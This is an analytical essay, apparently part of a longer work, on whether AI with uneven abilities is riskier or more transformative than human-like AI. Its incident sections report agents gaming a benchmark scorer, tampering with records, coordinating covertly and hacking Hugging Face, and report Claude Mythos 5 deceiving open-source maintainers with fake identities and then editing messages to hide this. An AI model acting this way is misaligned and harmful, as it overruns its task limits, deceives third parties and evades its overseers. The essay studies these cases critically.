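Finally, a system's abilities lead to harm only if somebody misuses the system or it acts in ways its developers didn't intend. The second is a failure of alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

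### Kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI by reference to humans and separately lists other strategically important kinds of AI. The definitions of four of these describe something dangerous, or at least drastic, that a system could do. The paper doesn't list the abilities each one needs, so the last column is a rough guess based on the definitions.

| Kind of AI | What it can do | What it could probably lack |
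|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Musical judgment, knowledge of history |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Hearing, recognizing faces |
| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence | Calculus, knowledge of art |
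| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development without people, producing markedly better systems | Speech, knowledge of popular culture |

*A Definition of AGI* says that such systems can arrive "before or after AGI". They could arrive after it because most well-educated adults don't know how to engineer a virus or attack a power grid, and a machine with exactly the abilities of one of those adults wouldn't know either. Human-level AI, as the 2025 paper defines it, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for these two harms.

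The other two probably need more of the human profile. A system that has to look after itself for years must remember what it did last month, and GPT-5 scored zero for that kind of memory. A system that does all of AI research must choose good experiments and notice when one has gone wrong, and models did badly at this on Epoch AI's own work. So a cyberwarfare AI with large gaps is easier to imagine than a recursive AI with them.

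### Speed, copies, knowledge and unfamiliar mistakes

An AI system could be worse than a human-like one for several reasons, and some of them have little to do with its profile.

Speed and copying are the differences from humans that people mention most. Suppose an AI agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000. A company that runs 100 of these agents once each has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once. With 10,000 agents, the chance is over 99.99%. A company with 10,000 human employees would also have trouble with rare harmful behavior, but people differ from one another, take months to hire and can't work around the clock or at many times their normal speed.

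A machine with an exactly human profile would still be software, and its owner could copy it 10,000 times. Speed and numbers are therefore reasons to worry about any capable AI, whatever its profile. They are also a reason not to use a single person as the reference point, because a test that compares one machine with one adult gives no information about many machines.

Wide knowledge is different, since it is part of an uneven profile. An attack that requires expertise in three fields normally takes a team, and every additional member is somebody who might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police. One system with knowledge of all three fields would remove that obstacle for whoever controls it. (It could also refuse, if its developers have trained it well.)

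An unlike system may also fail in ways that human experience doesn't predict. Supervisors know roughly what a tired, greedy or careless employee might do and take precautions, such as locking the cash register, but they have much less experience with language models. The experiments on abilities that have no human test, such as passing on a preference through lists of numbers, show how strange a model's behavior can be. Two incidents in July 2026 provide better evidence about whether such behavior can cause harm.

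### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what went wrong.

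OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Many had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's makers hadn't realized that some of the weaknesses can't be exploited. Looking for a way around the problem, the agents discovered they could leave messages for one another through a system they all used to install software. About 1,200 of them eventually used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

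Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for every task, and they could apparently have passed by submitting those flags. But they had read the paper about the benchmark, and concluded from it that a scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended method. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never included this check.

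Much of what the agents did next was meant to fool a check that didn't exist. Some tried to tamper with the target programs, others with the records of their own work or with the scoring itself. About 700 agents went on to attack the model-sharing company Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and many joined even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

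One of the agents acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the rest could learn from. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on the company's own 37-page account.

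The incident supports the worry about large groups of agents. Testing one agent, against a human or any other standard, would not have measured what 1,200 of them could do together. The incident also involved a failure that few supervisors would have expected, because students who get an impossible exam question may leave it blank, complain or copy from a neighbor, but they seldom break into another organization to study the marking scheme.

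But much of the agents' effectiveness came from delegating work, avoiding duplicated effort and taking risks for the group, as people in successful organizations do. Someone who thinks human-like abilities are the real danger could cite the same incident.

The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mainly at events between July 7 and 13. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

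### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The second incident happened later that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in nine of 43 runs.

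In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

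Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution was possible within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

The attack failed because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious also opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

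Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", because UK AISI had given the agents unrestricted internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. He is right that this limits what the incident can show about ordinary users. UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior, but it made them to find out the most that the models could do, which is the right test for a question about ability.

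Serious cases of such behavior appear to be rare. Anthropic investigated four other incidents, in which an outside partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The company then searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a closer review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. However, Claude did the reviewing, and even rare behavior matters when there are a great many runs.

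In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

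This matters for anyone who evaluates machines as they would people. In the grammar experiments described earlier, asking a model questions made it look less capable than it was, whereas here it made the model look safer than it was. People also say one thing and do another, and talk themselves into convenient beliefs. But an employer can usually learn something from a candidate's past, references and reputation, while a new model has none of these.

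### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best reassuring evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Those models had learned from more biology texts than any person could read. If wide knowledge were enough, the novices who used them should have done much better. A likely explanation is that laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. If so, the result would fit the necessary-abilities argument, because the task required the missing ability.

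It also helps explain why the serious incidents of 2026 involved computers. An agent can write code, create accounts and send messages by itself, but in biology it needs a person to do the lab work.

AI may still have helped. "No significant difference" means that chance could explain any difference the trial found, and a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If AI really raised the success rate from 30% to 40%, researchers comparing two groups of about 76 people each would detect the improvement only about one time in four.

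The models are also more than a year old, and the participants were novices. Transformer describes the danger from a "motivated, bad-intentioned expert" who already has the practical skills and needs a model only for what is missing. A trial with novices can't measure that danger, but it does weaken the claim that a chatbot could turn anyone into a bioweapons maker, at least for the models of 2025.

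### Could weak abilities keep people safe?

A catastrophe may require many abilities. Defeating all of humanity, for example, would take strategy, technical skill, secrecy, persuasion, control over physical things and much else. If a plan requires ten abilities and a system has an 80% chance of being good enough at each, independently of the others, the system has only about an 11% chance of being able to carry out the plan. On this view, the unevenness of AI makes it less dangerous, because a system with large gaps will probably lack something essential.

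But there may be many plans. If the system has an independent 11% chance of being able to carry out each of ten plans, the probability that it can carry out at least one is about 68%. Sotala stresses this point and calls such risks disjunctive because any one of several routes would be enough.

The two calculations give opposite impressions. Whether unlike profiles are more dangerous depends on how much the routes to catastrophe have in common. If every route requires long-term planning, a system that plans badly is blocked on all of them, and the number of routes hardly matters. If one route requires planning and another requires only persuasion, a single weakness gives little protection. Nobody has a reliable list of routes or of the abilities they need, so neither 11% nor 68% should be taken as an estimate.

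A shared weakness is a good safeguard while it lasts. But developers most want to repair the weaknesses that would block the most routes, since customers want agents that remember and plan. In the example of the 45 pairs, a system with 95 on nine abilities and 10 on memory can already do 36 of the harms. When its developers fix its memory, it gains the other nine all at once.

Uneven systems might also fail in public before they succeed. After the July incident, the UK institute decided to restrict internet access in its tests and monitor them live. If flawed systems keep making clumsy attempts, people will have time to improve their defenses.

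An attempt to take over the world can fail and still do terrible damage. Sotala separates two levels of advantage over humanity. The first, which comes from Bostrom, is enough to dominate the world completely. The second is enough to cause a catastrophe, defined as serious damage worldwide with ten million deaths or more. A system with serious weaknesses might fall far short of the first level and still reach the second. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AI systems act early, despite poor odds, because each expects a more capable rival to appear soon.

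### The case for fearing human-like AI more

The people who have done the most harm in history mostly used ordinary human abilities, such as persuading, organizing and giving orders. Sotala observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. The danger comes from holding a position of power, which people give to those they understand and trust.

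A human-like machine might be good at getting into such positions. Ying and colleagues want AI that people can predict and work with easily. That predictability would also make people more willing to hand over responsibility. Sotala describes a company where the AI officially only gives advice, but its advice has always been right, so no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. A system with bizarre gaps in its abilities would have trouble earning that kind of confidence.

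Transformer argues that narrow AI is dangerous enough, but concedes that some risks, such as loss of control, do depend on AGI. That concession is sensible, because a system trying to keep control of a country, or of its own computers, against determined human opposition would have to handle whatever its opponents tried next. Breadth helps with that more than a very high score in one field.

The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence. Mythos 5's attempt at persuasion failed against one careful volunteer. The OpenAI agents were much better at organizing each other, but it is easier for an agent to recruit copies of itself than for a politician to win over other people. Two incidents are limited evidence, but so far they fit the view that systems with uneven abilities can cause technical harms, while taking over institutions would require more human-like systems.

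### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor argues that calling AI "superhuman" does harm, whatever the machines do. In her view, the word implies that something is like us but more so. Superman can fly, but he also loves, grieves and doubts. Nobody calls cheetahs superhuman for outrunning us, because they are a different kind of thing.

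She argues that AI is a different kind of thing too. It has no consciousness, feels nothing and only performs tasks. Calling it superhuman because it performs them faster or better implies that performing tasks is all there is to being human. She sees the same reduction in OpenAI's definition of AGI, which counts only "economically valuable work". A day spent playing with one's child has no market price or correct solution, so it would not count.

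Vallor put this to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. Bengio, who later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, describes superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. He asked in reply whether she thought her brain wasn't a machine. She grants that the brain may compute in some sense, but she was shocked by his apparent refusal to accept that human intelligence goes well beyond what current AI tools do.

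She agrees with Bengio that putting unreliable systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons is dangerous and that they need better governance, but she says that nobody needs the word "superhuman" to make that case. The necessary-abilities argument supports her point, because one can state it entirely in terms of what a harm requires, without ranking machines above or below people.

The claim that the word causes damage is harder to assess. Vallor mentions audience members who respond "But so are we" when she calls ChatGPT a mere generator of language patterns, and she links the same ideology to schools that drill children for tests. Schools did that long before chatbots, and she traces the attitude back to the start of the Industrial Age. Her examples show that people talk this way, but not how much the talk changes how they treat each other. Part of her argument also depends on the disputed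 claim that AI has no inner life, though her point about reducing people to tasks would stand even if that claim were false.

Avoiding the word "superhuman" also has a drawback. The description "far above any person at finding weaknesses in software" is accurate and useful to whoever maintains the software. Vallor allows for this when she distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman.

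### Thresholds that name a harm

If human-level ability is the wrong warning sign, regulators and companies need another one. The main alternative is a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of one hazardous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks with these thresholds for hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company tests each new model and has to add protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, if the model reaches a threshold.

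Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher one. Anthropic could make both decisions without settling whether the models were AGI or whether they could remember new information, such as a story, for two days.

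These thresholds still refer to people, but as the users a model might help. A company testing whether a model gives dangerous help has to decide which users to consider, because a model that adds nothing for an expert may add a lot for a student. That choice matters as much here as it did for the definitions of AGI, and the laboratory trial covers only one of the possible choices.

The right threshold also depends on conditions outside the laboratory. Sotala points out that the level of skill with biological weapons that would pose a major risk depends on how good the defenses are. A threshold that made sense before a new vaccine technology might be too strict once the technology exists. A threshold for cyberattacks might become too lenient if attackers can reuse a tool that someone else's model has built.

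A more basic worry is that a company can only test for what it has thought of. It could overlook something in at least three ways.

The first, an unexpected method, is the easiest to deal with, because a threshold defined by a harm applies however a system causes it. If testers give a model a goal and let it choose its own approach, they may see abilities they hadn't looked for. The UK institute was testing technical hacking when it saw an agent use deception on real people, which it had never observed before. This happened because the institute had left internet access open, and it now plans tighter controls. Testers will have to build simulations realistic enough to bring out unexpected behavior without exposing real people to it.

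The second is a harm that isn't on companies' lists. A journalist discovered the ability to name the author of an anonymous text because she kept her own private tests. A framework limited to weapons and cyberattacks wouldn't have required anyone to check for this ability, although it could endanger a whistleblower. Companies can add such an ability to their lists once it is known, but that is a slow way to learn about a technology that changes quickly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 in biology but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

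The third is an ability that no single system has. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. A company that tests one agent at a time could find that each falls below every threshold, and then run 10,000 agents that cross a threshold together.

A human-level threshold has the advantage of covering harms that nobody thought to list, because a machine that could do everything people can do could also cause every harm that people can cause. That makes AGI a reasonable backstop for a regulator who doesn't trust the list to be complete. But the threshold would come too late for a system that is dangerous in only one way, and it wouldn't cover harms that no person or group of people could cause.

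In both July incidents, the behavior was discovered without a capability test. General monitoring, which nobody had designed for this purpose, alerted the UK institute's security team to unusual traffic leaving one of the institute's machines. The unauthorized activity had been going on for about three days by then. After learning of it, the team took roughly an hour to stop every run.

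## Whether unlike profiles change science and the economy more

Useful work usually takes several abilities together, whereas one hazardous ability can be enough to cause harm. A system that writes excellent code still needs someone to decide what to build, check the result and find people who want it. How much an uneven system can change the world therefore depends on what happens to the parts of the work it does badly.

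### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" refers only to the size of AI's effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra tied the term to a roughly tenfold increase in the world economy's growth rate. An increase from 3% to 30% a year would shorten the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone use a lower threshold. They call AI transformative if it irreversibly changes most of the important aspects of life, and "radically transformative" if the change is on the scale of the industrial revolution.

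A machine with any profile of abilities could meet these definitions. Many narrow systems together might meet them, while a perfect imitation of an educated adult might not if running it cost more than employing an adult.

People can agree that AI is transformative and still disagree about how much will change, such as whether the economy will double in three years or 23. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) counts even "transformative, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet" as normal.

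Testing for transformative AI in advance is also hard, because AI's effects depend on prices, laws and customers as well as on what a system can do. A government that wants an early warning has to measure abilities and then estimate how much they will change economic output.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have spent too much effort on imitating people, a goal he traces to Turing's imitation game. Machines that do what workers do are substitutes for them, and as these machines improve, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. If a machine instead does what workers can't, it makes them more productive. Their employer still needs them, so they can insist on a share of the gains.

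In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson also argues that machines with new abilities can create more value than machines that copy human ones. A machine that copies a bookkeeper saves at most what bookkeeping costs today, but one with new abilities can lead to products that nobody could make before. He still expects human-like AI to bring soaring productivity, more leisure and a better understanding of our own minds. His objection is that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate work and too little to extend what workers can do.

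Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill can make other people's skills more valuable. Satellite navigation, for instance, replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets. This hurt experienced drivers but allowed many more people to earn money by driving.

How closely a machine resembles a worker is also a poor guide to whether it will replace that worker. Power looms have almost nothing in common with weavers, yet they put weavers out of work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) model two kinds of tool, one that amplifies a programmer's effort and one that writes code for the programmer to review. The two would play identical roles in their model if AI cost nothing to use.

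Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power still holds despite these objections, since workers do lose power when employers stop needing them. But whether employers still need them depends on which tasks the machine leaves undone, and a machine very unlike humans could leave few. His claim that machines unlike humans create more value has a different problem. A huge improvement in one task may add little to the output of the whole job.

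### A hundred times faster at half the job

Suppose a job consists of two equally important tasks, and AI makes the first 100 times faster without affecting the second. The gain depends on how well more of the first task can make up for less of the second. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a firm that minimizes costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The elasticity is very high for two brands of coffee and zero for left and right shoes.

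If *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two tasks that get done, relative to before, then output is:

Y = [½aᵖ + ½bᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

This formula is the generalized mean that Fourati applied to ability scores, used here for production. With σ = ½, p is −1 and the formula gives the harmonic mean, so output is 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1), or about 1.98 times what it was.

| Elasticity of substitution | First task 100 times faster | First task infinitely fast | 100 times faster, and workers can switch tasks |
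|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the tasks substitute fully for each other) | 50.5 | No limit | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 10 |
| ½ | 1.98 | 2 | 3.3 |
| ¼ | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.4 |
| 0 (output strictly requires both) | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |

An even machine that makes both tasks twice as fast doubles output in every row. At an elasticity of ½, it raises output slightly more than the uneven machine that is 100 times faster at one task, but at an infinite elasticity the uneven machine adds far more. So we can't tell which kind of profile raises output more until someone has measured the elasticity.

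The second and third columns assume that the same people keep spending the same time on each task. Demirer et al., who use the same kind of formula, call this a significant simplification. In the last column, workers move to the slow task when the fast one no longer needs them. If a product used to take an hour of each task, it now takes 36 seconds of one and an hour of the other, so the same staff can make almost twice as many, even though output strictly requires both tasks. The slow task limits the gain in both cases, but much less when workers can move.

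### When nobody can see the gaps

These calculations take for granted that people know which task the machine is good at. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, asks what happens when they don't. His model makes four assumptions:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer follows a random walk along the line, so neighboring tasks have related answers, but even a small step can bring a surprise.
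2. The AI knows the correct answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points, it guesses by drawing a straight line.
3. The expected squared error of a guess is the distance to the known point on one side, times the distance to the one on the other side, divided by the gap between them. It is largest in the middle of a wide gap.
4. Using the AI for a task is worth 1 minus this error divided by *q*, the amount of error the user can tolerate. Not using it is worth 0. Users know how reliable the AI is on average, but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

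The first result is that averaging over the gaps makes the AI look safer than it is. Gans compares it to a bridge with alternating 2-meter and 8-meter spans, where the long ones sag. The average span is 5 meters, but 80% of the walk across is on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. The effect is stronger with randomly scattered points, where a typical task falls in a gap twice as long as average. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) one would expect from the average gap. Someone who has to use the AI for every task or none should use it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ).

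Suppose λ is 1, which makes the average error 1/3. A lawyer who can tolerate an error of only 1/4 should refuse the AI. But if the software showed how reliable each answer was, the lawyer could use only the answers that were reliable enough, and Gans's formula gives this an average value of about 0.26 per task. If developers double λ instead, the AI becomes worth using even without this signal, with a value of 0.33, and the signal then adds only another 0.13. A reliability signal can therefore make an AI useful before it is accurate enough to use on every task, but it adds less value after that.

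Doubling λ also leaves the AI just as uneven. The spans of the bridge shrink to 1 and 4 meters, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. This follows from the assumption that new knowledge is added at random. Training the AI on its known weaknesses would even out the gaps, but Gans treats that as a separate investment. Gans's model covers only whether people use the AI, not what happens to its output afterward, and he doesn't fit it to data from any real system.

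A machine whose abilities are unlike people's has a disadvantage that doesn't depend on its average ability. Users have to discover each of its unfamiliar weaknesses by experience, which Gans shows is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

### What happened when programmers got AI

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The models are long out of date, but the worse performance is what one would expect from users who couldn't tell where the tool was unreliable.

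Software provides the best recent evidence, because programmers leave detailed records of each stage of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal two months early.

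AI may not have caused the entire increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Pull requests also got larger, so developers probably weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target.

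The difficulty moved to review. Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

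Programmers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterward, which is reassuring, though serious flaws can take longer to show up. If the automated reviews were good enough, the company removed a bottleneck; otherwise it only stopped measuring one. The study can't settle which happened because it didn't measure how much the added code was worth.

Demirer and colleagues tracked software work from code changes to finished releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each AI user with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Together, the three raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

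However, the 180% figure includes tools that the 30% figure leaves out. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, the increase in commits was about 140%, still far more than 30%.

The shrinking gains fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is close to strict dependence. At that elasticity, where a tool enters the process matters a great deal. Suppose each stage gives equal weight to the previous stage's output and to new human effort. An infinitely fast tool two stages before release would then raise final output by only about 10%, while a tool that doubled output one stage before release would raise it by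 about 21%.

The estimate depends on the model, and other causes could produce a similar pattern. For example, a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use. But the results from app stores are similar. The number of new apps rose, while the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or customers hadn't found them yet.

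These results show that code-writing ability far above the human level helped much less with producing finished software than with producing code, because people still did the later work. They are not evidence that a more human-like AI would have done better. The results are averages over tools from 2022 to 2026, and newer agents can take on more of the later stages.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

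The case for unlike profiles is much stronger in mathematics. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations described earlier answered a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours. If every agent had worked the whole time, that would be 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but no mathematics department could organize work on this scale in less than four days.

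Several things made the solution possible. The agents ran on OpenAI's new internal model, and separate groups worked on each version of the question, including the versions that would settle it in opposite ways. The researchers learned where to concentrate from a smaller success, in which nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can also blow up. OpenAI then moved agents over from other famous problems and gave them the Euler result. Its researchers also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem.

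The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the key strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, but the prize problem required a smooth one, and the agents overcame this last obstacle. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the computation cost several million dollars.

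How much the agents benefited from rival researchers' work is in dispute. OpenAI started its own work after hearing rumors about work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used OpenAI's models and others. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

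The last factor was a reliable way to tell whether the proof was correct. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verified it in another 17 hours. People then only had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the one mathematicians had asked about.

Checking matters so much because failed attempts do little harm if they can be reliably discarded. Suppose agents produce 10,000 attempted proofs, of which ten are correct. A perfect checker would keep only those ten. A human expert who catches 99% of the incorrect proofs would still let through about 100 of them, so fewer than one in ten of the proofs that passed would be correct. The result depends more on the checker as the agents make more attempts.

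Even in mathematics, understanding is a bottleneck after a proof is verified, because researchers need to follow a proof to build on it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof of their related result in August, but its English explanation was barely readable, according to Scientific American. They started going through the proof step by step to write a version that other researchers could follow. According to Quanta Magazine, the result also has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules.

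### Research without an answer key

Much of science has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents in one such field, AI research, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for AI model use, and further credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

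The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents came up with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, then ruled them out using small hand-built or synthetic datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with time left and more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

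A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain this, because the agents had fairly good evidence that their work was weak. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments.

The Navier–Stokes success and this failure differed in more than how easy the work was to check. OpenAI's agents had a stronger model and a much larger budget. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, but two questions are a very small sample. A fairer comparison would give an open-ended question to thousands of agents running on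 the newest models. That would be expensive, and somebody would still have to pick out the good papers.

The result agrees with Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, where models also handled well-defined tasks better than those that required judgment.

### Will AI or institutions set the pace?

On November 10, 2026, two groups published nearly opposite views of what comes next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

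The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. Since October 2025, the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. METR put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which roughly gives the forecasters' figure of 1.7 times the old pace due to AI alone.

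Each step is uncertain. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. The 80% figure is an acknowledged guess. METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this. Most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so they provide little evidence about the kind of research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at.

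Besides that estimate, the forecasters extended the trend in how much more productive AI company staff say they have become, which gave a date of mid-2028, and the trend in how much of its research Anthropic says it has automated, which gave late 2027. They warn that staff may overestimate their own gains. Their past forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at only about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer for November.

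Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and call it transformative. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they cite the rejected papers as early evidence that agents can't yet do AI research on their own.

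Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical drug that takes ten years to develop, four for discovery and six for clinical trials. AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total to six years, which is useful but not revolutionary. People who want to protect existing institutions often end their analysis there. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could shorten the trials. Halving the trials as well would cut the total to three years.

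Both groups could be partly right. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't need to persuade hospitals or regulators first, so progress inside the company could be very fast while medicine changed slowly. The groups disagree more deeply about whether much more capable AI would remove the slow steps elsewhere. Faster software research doesn't settle that question, because researchers running a clinical trial still have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

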